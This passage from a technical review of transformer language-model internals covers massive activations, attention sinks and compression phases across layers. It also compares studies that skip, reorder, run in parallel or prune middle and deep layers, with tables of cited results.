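The growth comes from a few coordinates of the vector, whose extreme values researchers call massive activations.

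### How the first token grows and shrinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention sublayer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards one particular direction.
2. An early MLP amplifies that direction. Its output grows with the square of the vector's component along it, and lands in a few coordinates.
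3. Most later layers add far smaller amounts to those coordinates, so the extreme values persist in the residual stream.
4. One or more layers near the end write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

More than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary develop massive activations when they come first in the input, so the cause is the token's position rather than its meaning.

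The attention sink follows from normalisation. Rescaling a vector with a few very large coordinates produces almost the same sparse vector whatever the token was, so its key is nearly constant. A head can then learn queries that match this key when nothing else in the text does.

Sun and colleagues list the sublayers where the large values appear and disappear. Converted to layers counted from 0, they are:

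| Model | Layers | Values appear in layer | Relative depth | Values disappear in layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 1 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 3 | 0.08 | 38–39 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 3–4 | 0.11–0.15 | 26–27 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 4 | 0.09 | 44–47 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 6 | 0.17 | 34–35 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 39 | 1.00 |

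In the two Qwen families, the compression phase starts at nearly the same layer as the model gets deeper. It starts in layer 4 of both Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, whereas a constant relative depth would put the start in layer 7 of the 14B model. In Llama 2, however, the start moves from layer 1 to layer 3 with only eight more layers.

In all six models, the cancellation that ends the phase takes place within the last four layers, whereas the last 15% of a 48-layer model would be about seven layers. The difference arises partly because the two teams measure different things. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compare the lengths of whole vectors, and they find that the other tokens' vectors begin to grow at 40–60% of depth. Models even out the lengths more by enlarging those vectors than by shrinking the first token's. The 20% and 85% boundaries are best read as rough averages.

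### Sink rate, matrix entropy and mixing score

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues track three quantities across the layers. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j in one head, and the T tokens are numbered from 0.

A head's sink score is its average attention weight on the first token, taken over all T tokens: (1/T) · Σᵢ Aᵢ₀. A layer's sink rate is the share of its heads whose sink score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.

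Matrix entropy measures compression. Stack the token vectors at one layer as the rows of a matrix X, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values in descending order. Each σⱼ² is the part of the total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. With pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ², the entropy is

H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

The entropy is low when nearly everything lies along one or two directions. The "compression valley" in the paper's title is the drop in this entropy across the middle layers.

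The mixing score is the entropy of each token's attention weights, averaged over all tokens. A higher score means that tokens spread their attention more widely. In most of the models, the score falls from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. These values imply a scale from 0 to 1, so the entropies are presumably divided by their maximum.

### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

Massive activations and low matrix entropy have to occur together, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove. Let x₀ be the first token's vector, M its squared length and R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Let θᵢ be the angle between xᵢ and x₀, and define the alignment

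α = (1/R) · Σᵢ≠₀ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ,

which is 0 if all the other vectors are perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if they all lie along it. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof is short. σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the rows have along any single direction. Along the direction of x₀, the first token contributes M and the others contribute αR, so the maximum can't be smaller than their sum. Dividing by the total, M + R, gives the minimum share of the leading direction:

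p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R).

If the first token has length 100, the other 99 have length 1, and there is no alignment, then M is 10,000, R is 99 and α is 0. At least 10,000/10,099, or 99.0%, of the squared length therefore lies in one direction. The entropy is at most about 0.10, compared with 4.61 if all 100 vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another. If the first token had length 10, the guaranteed share would be only 50%.

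The bound is tight in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Pythia 410M, where σ₁² closely follows the squared norm of the first token's representation.

As the same example shows, a valley in matrix entropy doesn't mean that the model has discarded information about the text, which limits the entropy's use as a measure of compression. The vectors of the 99 ordinary tokens could still be perpendicular to one another, in which case leaving out the first token would raise the entropy back to 4.60. Every layer also normalises each vector before using it, which removes the difference in length.

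In separate tests by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, performance on 32 embedding tasks, such as classifying or retrieving texts by their vectors, peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, 10–20% above the early and late layers. Next-token prediction, measured with the logit lens, by contrast kept improving to the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply.

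The embedding results fit a middle phase that holds general features of a text, but they also fit the feature engineering stage of Lad and colleagues, which requires no compression. The multiple-choice results fit the four stages better, because the change comes near the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, and the three-phase account has no boundary there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues considered splitting the middle phase at that point but decided against it because massive activations neither appear nor disappear there.

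### How general the pattern is

The evidence comes from models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters, including the Pythia family, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B. In all of them, sinks, low entropy and a very long first vector occur together in the middle layers. Mathematics, code and web text gave similar results in tests with 5,000 examples from each dataset, but the plots for the three largest models are based on a single maths problem.

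Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the three quantities change together from layer to layer. They correlated the change in the length of the first token's vector with the change in entropy at the same layer, and with the change in sink rate one layer later. When the length suddenly grows, entropy collapses and sinks follow. However, the link with entropy is partly a consequence of the theorem, and most models have only a few large jumps, so a handful of layers can determine the correlation.

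Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues got stronger evidence from an ablation. When they disabled the layer-0 MLP that produces the massive activation in Llama 3 8B, both the sinks and the compression disappeared. In some other models, the compression disappeared but the sinks remained.

Because of that MLP's location, the mixing phase of Llama 3 8B is also a single layer, 3% of the stack instead of 20%. Models like Pythia 410M have no single layer where mixing ends, because the massive activation builds up in several steps. Preventing it in Pythia 410M required disabling the MLPs in layers 0 and 5 to 7.

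Two models reach a similar state by other means. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the model shrinks the later tokens' vectors instead of enlarging the first token's. GPT OSS gives every head a learned option to attend to nothing, yet its heads still use the first token as a sink. Its sink rate rises and falls from one layer to the next, probably because layers with full attention alternate with layers limited to a local window.

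Sun and colleagues tested the causal link differently, by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch and changing one thing at a time. Their sink ratio serves a similar purpose to the sink rate.

| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each sublayer's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
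| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A gate on each channel of the attention output | 4.5% | 202 |

Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1 in all five models. The second and third models have sinks without massive activations of the usual size, while the fourth has gigantic activations and few sinks. The Llama 3 8B ablation therefore shows what one trained model relies on. A model that never had massive activations during training can learn to form sinks some other way, so the massive activations used to mark the phases don't always occur together with sinks in the attention heads.

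### Previous-token heads at both ends

The refinement phase contains heads that research on induction would lead us to expect much earlier. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that in the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a typical head in layer 0 attends diffusely, one in layer 16 attends to the sink, and one in layer 23 has a sharp pattern determined by position. The late layers of their models contain previous-token heads and identity heads, which attend to the current token itself. In the name circuit and in Xu's models, previous-token heads are concentrated in the early layers.

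The label describes only where a head attends, so there is no contradiction. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B and an identity head in the last (*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*). Both depend on rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster than others. The fast pairs change a lot between neighbouring positions, so a head that relies on them can learn a match that is strongest at an exact distance, 0 for an identity head or 1 for a previous-token head.

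Bloom 1.7B, the only model without rotary encoding in one of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' comparisons, returned to diffuse attention in its last layers. This supports a role for rotary encoding in sharp late attention, though a single model may differ for other reasons. Rotary encoding operates in every layer, so it can explain how a sharp positional head works but not why so many appear late. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that identity heads replace sinks in limiting exchange between tokens. Unlike a sink, an identity head writes something substantial, which may strengthen information already at that position.

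Late previous-token heads probably have a different function from the early ones that supply induction heads, since their output comes too late for induction heads in the early-middle layers. By the last layers, the residual stream at the preceding position mostly encodes a prediction of the current token, which the model has already received as input. The benefit of copying from there is unclear, and these experiments did not include disabling late previous-token heads to test for one.

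If a model has previous-token heads in both its early and late layers, their average relative depth may fall in the middle, where there are few. A comparison across model sizes should then track the early and late groups separately. But this split doesn't explain every outlier in the earlier data. The strongest previous-token head in OLMo 1B is too late for the early group and too early for the refinement phase.

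### Can early attention be both diffuse and local?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call attention in the early layers diffuse, while Lad and colleagues call it local. These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different measurements. Lad and colleagues add up the attention on preceding tokens within distances from 1 to 16, and average over heads and positions. The mixing score measures only how evenly attention is spread, regardless of distance.

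Suppose a token can attend to 200 positions. Perfectly even attention would put 2.5% on the previous five tokens and have an entropy of 1 on the normalised scale. Three invented heads show how the measurements differ:

| Head | Attention to previous five tokens | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Early: half on the previous five, half spread over the rest | 50% | 0.78 |
| Middle: 90% on the first token, 10% spread over the rest | 0.3% | 0.16 |
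| Late: 90% on the preceding token, 10% spread over the rest | 90% | 0.16 |

The early head is far more local than the middle one and also far more diffuse. Half of its attention goes to neighbouring tokens, twenty times what they would get if attention were uniform, while the other half is spread across the whole text. Both teams can therefore be right about the change from early to middle layers, where attention sinks reduce both local attention and entropy.

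Averaging over heads can produce the same result even if no single head is both local and diffuse. If four of a layer's 16 heads attended only to the preceding token and the other 12 attended evenly to all tokens, the layer would average 27% of its attention on the previous five tokens and an entropy of 0.75. A layer with 16 similar heads could have the same averages but no previous-token heads, so these averages can't show at what depth previous-token heads occur.

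The late head is harder to reconcile with both accounts. If previous-token heads were common in the refinement phase, local attention should rise again in the last layers, but Lad and colleagues report that it keeps declining with depth. Most late positional heads may be identity heads, which attend to the current token, and a sum over preceding tokens leaves that token out. Alternatively, late previous-token heads may be too few to affect the average. Counting the heads of each type in the last layers of the same models would decide between these explanations.

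### Gated and mixed attention

If heads use sinks to stay idle, an architecture with another way to keep them idle might not need the middle phase. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies a head's output by values between 0 and 1 computed from the current residual stream. In their experiments, the gate cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

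The gate has to respond to the current context, since sink ratios stayed above 40% when Sun and colleagues tried gates with fixed values. A responsive gate for each head lowered the ratio to 6.4%, but a single gate shared by all heads lowered it only to 31.2%. This fits the idea that sinks let individual heads switch off.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained models with the Pythia 410M architecture with and without gates. Gating reduced average first-token attention from 8.4% to 1.3% and the largest activation from 320 to 67. In the ungated model, the first token's vector became much longer than the others in the middle-to-late layers, and gating greatly reduced this difference. Gating therefore weakened two of the defining signs of the compression phase together.

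*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) separately compares matrix compression in models with about 450 million parameters and 29 or 32 layers. The standard model went through the three phases. The gated model had no clear compression valley, and the valley was milder in models that mix information from early attention projections into every later layer. Among these mixing models, ResFormer reuses the values from the first layer, while ExoFormer learns a separate set of queries, keys, values and gates from the token embeddings.

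| Model | Average attention to first token | Dimensions for 99% of variance | Similarity between tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.258 | 839 | 0.54 | 14.79 |
| Gated | 0.009 | 880 | 0.63 | 14.64 |
| ResFormer | 0.021 | 854 | 0.66 | 14.32 |
| ExoFormer | 0.008 | 890 | 0.57 | 14.13 |

All the altered models predict slightly better than the standard one, so a strong compression phase isn't necessary for good prediction at this scale. Their vectors also occupy more dimensions on average, but their token vectors point in, if anything, more similar directions (fourth column). Cosine similarity ignores length, so this fits the suspicion that much of the valley in a standard model comes from one very long vector.

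Su argues that ExoFormer can devote more of its depth to refinement because the extra projections preserve each token's identity. Using a low point in the similarity between tokens as the marker, Su finds that refinement takes up about two-thirds of ExoFormer's layers and one-third of the standard model's. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use a different marker and put refinement at 15% of depth, about half of Su's figure for the standard model. The longer phase in ExoFormer may therefore depend on how one defines refinement.

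If massive activations and sinks define the three phases, these results rule them out as a universal sequence. The exception matters for deployed models, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate. There is some support for the weaker claim that layers at a given depth do similar work with or without sinks. When Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the next token, the losses were comparable for the gated and ungated models. The prediction therefore seems to develop similarly through the layers of both models, even though only the ungated one has a pronounced compression phase.

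## Skipping, reordering and parallel running of middle layers

Removing one middle layer from a language model, or swapping two neighbouring ones, usually does little harm to its predictions. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) changed many middle layers at once. (This is a different team from the one that traced massive activations, whose first author is also named Sun.) The paper compares the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line. If each painter adds only a few strokes in a shared style, the picture should change little when a painter is missing or the order changes.

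### Six ways to run the middle layers

Most of the experiments use Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a text in both directions instead of predicting the next token. The researchers did not retrain either model, although the standard evaluation for BERT includes some fine-tuning. They left about the same number of layers untouched at each end and altered the M layers in between. The six variants, from least to most harmful, are:

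| Variant | What happens to the M middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | They run in parallel, and their average output goes through them again, for three passes in all |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| Reversed | They run from last to first |
| Parallel | All receive the same input, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs |
| Skipped | None of them runs |
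| Middle repeat | The centre layer runs M times in place of all of them |

Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 on ARC science questions, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (maths word problems). They rescaled each score so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the intact model, then took the median. For BERT, they averaged the scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

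In most variants, performance declined gradually as M grew, but in middle repeat it soon fell to chance. The middle layers therefore seem to share a common format for their inputs and outputs but perform different functions, since copies of one layer can't replace the others. Repeating the centre layer also pushed the residual stream away from its usual values. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, had seen representations explode in image networks that naively shared layers. The looped tabular model showed that this need not happen when a layer is trained to be repeated.

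Shuffling layers can reduce accuracy more than reversing them. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports that a tabular model's accuracy was 0.806 with its layers in the normal order, 0.682 with them reversed and 0.650 with them shuffled.

Sun and colleagues show most of their scores as curves. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, give exact figures for similar changes to Llama 2 7B:

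| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 shuffled | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

The rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 is noticeable but far from a collapse. It means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from 16% to 11%.

Parallel running does about as well as shuffling here, whereas Sun and colleagues found it clearly worse. The reason may be that they average the parallel outputs. If fᵢ(h) is what layer i adds to the residual stream h, the average output of M layers is

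h + (1/M) · Σᵢ fᵢ(h),

so each layer contributes only 1/M of its usual amount. Calvo González and colleagues add the contributions at full strength. This would also explain why looping helps, and why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to M: each extra pass restores some of the missing contribution. Sun and colleagues had a different idea, that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, as a painter of wheels needs to see a car first. Both effects could be at work.

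### Which tasks suffer most

Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most variants, while scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande held up better. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on the order of layers. In one GSM8K answer, Llama 2 7B with a few layers run in parallel set up the right calculations but multiplied 16.50 by 3 and got 50.50.

Part of the explanation may be that GSM8K requires a long answer in which every number is correct, so small errors add up. But multiple-choice tests also differ in how much accuracy they lose. When Calvo González and colleagues ran layers 10 to 28 of Llama 2 7B in parallel pairs, accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.8% to 35.2%, about halfway to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, fell only from 80.1% to 78.3%. When the pairs started at layer 14, MMLU accuracy was still 45.3%,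 so the order of the layers just below the middle seems to matter most for these questions.

### Does the middle scale with depth?

Sun and colleagues repeated the skipping experiment on Llama 2 13B and 70B, which have 40 and 80 layers. The curves for all three models were similar when plotted against the percentage of layers skipped. This suggests that the robust middle layers occupy a similar fraction of each model, though the experiment can't show exactly where they begin and end.

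They also compared the residual streams at different layers by cosine similarity and found distinct beginning, middle and ending groups. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the ending group was always a single layer, while the beginning group took up a smaller share of the layers in larger models. The boundaries between groups therefore don't stay at the same relative depth across model sizes. In their summary, they describe the beginning group as growing in proportion to the number of layers, which is inconsistent with a shrinking share. Some similarity between neighbouring layers is inevitable, because the residual stream carries forward everything earlier layers wrote.

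### Many short paths, or one estimate refined

Tolerance of this kind was familiar from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained it by writing out the sum that a residual network computes. With two blocks f₁ and f₂ and input y₀, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

In a network with two blocks, information can pass through or bypass each one, which gives four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. VGG, an older design without bypasses, has only one path, and deleting any layer reduced its accuracy to chance.

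Veit and colleagues found that the error of a 54-block network rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs, much as an ensemble of models gets gradually worse when it loses members. More than 95% of the paths through the network pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came from paths of about 20 blocks or fewer.

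The paths do not contribute independently, however, because f₂ is nonlinear, so its output for y₀ + f₁(y₀) is not the sum of its outputs for the two parts. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, also asked how a layer could work properly when its input keeps changing. They proposed that a group of successive blocks estimates the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the others correct it, so a later block can still use its input if one correction is missing.

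If successive blocks refine the same features, the features at each block should differ from their final values by zero on average, and the spread of the differences should shrink from block to block. Greff and colleagues found this pattern in the first three of four groups of blocks in a 50-layer image network. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the first few layers mostly build new representations and the higher ones refine them.

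Designers of image networks separate groups of blocks by changing the size of the representation, and Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks of compatible size. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so nothing in the architecture shows where one stage should end.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, apply the refinement idea to language models. Under their "iterative inference" hypothesis, the residual stream serves as a guess at the next token, and many components act to reduce its error. This fits the mild effect of shuffling. The failure of middle repeat limits how much the hypothesis can explain, because if all the layers made the same kind of correction, it should be easier to replace them with copies of a single layer.

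### Self-repair

A deletion can also look harmless because other components make up for it. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an early example of this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on another prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally push against the leading answer, did so less. The model was trained without dropout, so exposure to missing components during training can't be the cause.

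Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this offsets around 30% of the head's direct contribution. A few MLP neurons that oppose the head's output also oppose it less once the head is removed.

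Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to detect the damage. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of the main signal for the verdict. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it points to the opposite verdict. A later component r contributes

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1, for example, the component works against the verdict by 0.5 normally and supports it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it looks like a backup. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. In the name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. The 81 components were chosen because they write words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may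 not hold more widely.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find backups by measuring the effect of removing a candidate, once with the main component present and once without it. Removing a real backup has a much larger effect when the main component is absent.

Rushing and Nanda remark, however, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, though they call this evidence anecdotal. If they are right, reordering layers in a way that separates these two head types should do lasting damage.

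### What a swap can detect

In a 12-layer model with a previous-token head in layer 2 and an induction head in layer 5, the induction head works only if the previous-token head has already written its output.

| Change | Order of layers | Is the record there in time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 1 **2** 3 4 **5** 6 7 8 9 10 11 | Yes |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 1 3 **2** 4 **5** 6 7 8 9 10 11 | Yes |
| Swap 4 and 5 | 0 1 **2** 3 **5** 4 6 7 8 9 10 11 | Yes |
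| Reverse 3 to 8 | 0 1 **2** 8 7 6 **5** 4 3 9 10 11 | Yes |
| Reverse 2 to 9 | 0 1 9 8 7 6 **5** 4 3 **2** 10 11 | No |
| Shuffle 2 to 9 | Varies | Half the time |
| Run 2 to 9 in parallel | 2 to 9 together | No |
| Loop 2 to 9 in parallel | 2 to 9 together, three times | From the second pass |

There are 11 possible adjacent swaps, and none puts layer 5 before layer 2. A swap breaks the link only when the two heads are in the two layers being exchanged. The model could therefore keep working after any one swap, as in the experiments of Lad and colleagues, and still depend completely on the order of these heads. Running layers in parallel pairs can miss this dependence in the same way, which may be why Calvo González and colleagues could do it with so many layers.

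When a head relies on a head in the layer just before it, another head in an earlier layer may supply the same input. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 both come before the induction heads in layer 5. Swapping layers 4 and 5 would make L4H11 run too late for those induction heads to use its output, but L2H2 would still run before them.

Reversal is a stronger test because it inverts every pair of layers inside its range, but it doesn't change the order of two heads if one is outside that range. Sun and colleagues centred their ranges on the middle of the stack, so in the 12-layer example the range has to cover eight layers before it inverts layers 2 and 5. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, it would have to cover nearly the whole stack. Mild damage from a short reversal is therefore not evidence about a pair of heads this early.

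The table may also help to explain why random order did less harm than reversal, since a shuffle leaves a given pair in the right order half the time and reversal never does. A shuffle is less likely to preserve a longer chain. The four attention steps from previous-token heads to name movers in the name circuit, for example, would stay in order in only one shuffle out of 24. If most of the model's work depended on such chains, shuffling a large part of the middle should be disastrous. The gradual decline suggests that much of the middle layers' contribution to these benchmarks doesn't depend on a fixed order, at least among the layers shuffled.

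The benchmarks don't show whether induction still worked, because they don't measure it, and Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling induction heads hardly reduced few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters. A direct test would be to reverse only layers 2 to 5 of such a model and measure its accuracy on repeated random tokens.

The same reasoning applies to whole stages. Layers 15 to 25 of Llama 2 7B lie at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.81. This range falls almost entirely within the prediction ensembling stage of the four-stage proposal and the compression phase of the three-phase one. Shuffling these layers mostly rearranges a single stage, so the mild result is compatible with both proposals. The centred reversals cross the proposed boundary at the midpoint, and their gradual effect is evidence against a sharp boundary there, but not against a gradual change.

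Reordering layers degraded Pythia 6.9B more than Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. This is possibly because Pythia's attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, so more of its computation may depend on the order of neighbouring layers.

### Exchanging layers and substituting them

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates two tests that researchers often treat as one. Interchange swaps two layers, so both still run. Replacement overwrites one layer with a copy of the other. In Qwen3-8B, interchanging layers 25 and 26 changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.056, while replacement gave 0.334. Sun and colleagues also found copying worse than reordering. In Llama 3.1 8B both tests usually gave small values, and in GPT-2 medium they gave similar results.

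In Qwen3-8B, interchanging neighbouring layers did about half as much damage as replacement on average, but for layers three apart the two did almost equal damage. Layers 2 and 5 in the example are also three apart, and interchanging them would put the induction head first. Garcia did not trace the damage to particular heads, so the result is consistent with broken circuits but does not establish them as the cause.

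The ratio also depends on the number of layers. In small models that Garcia trained with 6, 12 and 24 layers, interchange did 1.37, 1.01 and 0.60 times as much damage as replacement, so the same swap evidently tests something different in a shallow model than in a deep one. The middle layers are also not always uniform. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, layer 13 was far harder to replace than the layers around it.

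*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the idea that middle layers are interchangeable. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all fine-tuned to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were hard to swap, while DeepSeek's layers became more interchangeable with depth.

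But their "swap" replaces one layer's output with another's. Replacing layer 3's output with layer 6's makes the model run layers 4 to 6 twice, while replacing layer 6's output with layer 3's skips them. The experiment therefore repeats and skips layers but never reorders them, so it can't contradict the reordering results.

Chauhan and colleagues also found that the task matters. Layers were less replaceable for "if … then" rules than for rules about all members of a group, such as "All blue things are nice", and they suggest that conditional rules may be harder for the models.

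## Removing deep layers, or only their attention

Skipping some of a model's middle layers lowers its scores gradually. Depth pruning permanently deletes layers to make a model smaller and faster. Two papers from March 2024 found that removing deep layers hurt performance least, which raised the question of whether those layers do anything useful. In GPT-2, the mover and suppression heads are in these deep layers.

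### Choosing layers by how little they change

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a block of n consecutive layers whose output resembles its input. They take the last token of a text and measure the angular distance between its vectors at layers l and l+n:

d(l, n) = (1/π) · arccos( hₗ · hₗ₊ₙ / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊ₙ‖) ).

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.81. They average the distance over many texts and delete the block with the smallest average. They then "heal" the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

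In seven models with 32 to 80 layers, the smallest distances were mostly among the deeper layers, excluding the very last. As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2 all have 32 layers, so the number of layers can't explain why their accuracy dropped at such different points.

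A simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last, worked almost as well after healing but badly without it.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately. A layer's block influence is

BIₗ = 1 − average over tokens of cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁),

and they remove the layers with the lowest scores. The table gives their results for Llama 2 without any retraining.

| Test | 7B, intact | 7B, 9 of 32 layers removed | 13B, intact | 13B, 10 of 40 layers removed |
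|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for MMLU in the pruned 13B model, which would still be a small loss.

A model can keep its MMLU score after losing layers and still become much worse at predicting text. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. This means the typical probability it assigned to the correct next token fell from about 12% to 2.5%.

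Mathematics was more fragile in the healed models too. In Llama 2 70B, scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deep layers matter more for reasoning, though HellaSwag is an odd test of reasoning because it asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Long answers alone don't seem to explain the drop, because MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. But the intact model scored only about 43% that way and 69% when answering directly, so this test may not have depended much on the written reasoning.

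### Losses that do not add up

Deleting layers 20 and 21 together may harm a model more than the sum of the harm from deleting each alone. Su, Xiang and colleagues measured this difference in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) by evaluating about 53,000 pruned versions of four models. They divided each model into groups of two layers and tried removing every possible set of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model.

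For a set S of groups, let c(S) be the rise in loss from removing all of them. The interaction share is the average absolute difference between c(S) and the sum of the rises from removing each group alone, divided by the average absolute value of c(S). It would be zero if these rises added up to c(S) for every set.

| Model | Two groups removed | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21% | 50% (six groups) |
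| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 31% (six groups) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 25% (six groups) |
| Qwen3 14B | 11% | 22% (four groups) |

Each model has three to five critical groups, usually including the first ones, whose individual removal more than doubles perplexity. Removing two of these does less damage than the sum of their separate effects, because removing one is enough to make the model fail. Among the other groups, removing two that are close together does more damage than the sum, and this extra damage fades over roughly three to six layers. Single-layer deletions, like those of Lad and colleagues, can therefore make a run of neighbouring layers look less important than it is.

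Without repair, the best way to remove eight or more layers was always to take them from two or three separate places. The best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. Su and colleagues then repaired each pruned model with a linear map, fitted so that the last layer before a gap approximates the output of the missing layers. With this repair, the best choice became one block, or one block and another short run. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed show how much the choice matters:

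| Layers removed | Repaired? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7 |
| Best set for an unrepaired model | No | 84.2 |
| The same set | Yes | 44.1 |
| Block with the most similar input and output | Yes | 94.0 |
| Best set for a repaired model | Yes | 35.1 |

Across the four models, perplexity was 5% to 33% higher than the best repaired result when the layers were chosen before considering the repair, and 11% to 189% higher when they were chosen by similarity. Removing one deep block and then healing the model may therefore work partly because the repair can replace what the block did. But fine-tuning is more flexible than a linear map, so the best layers to remove could differ again with fine-tuning.

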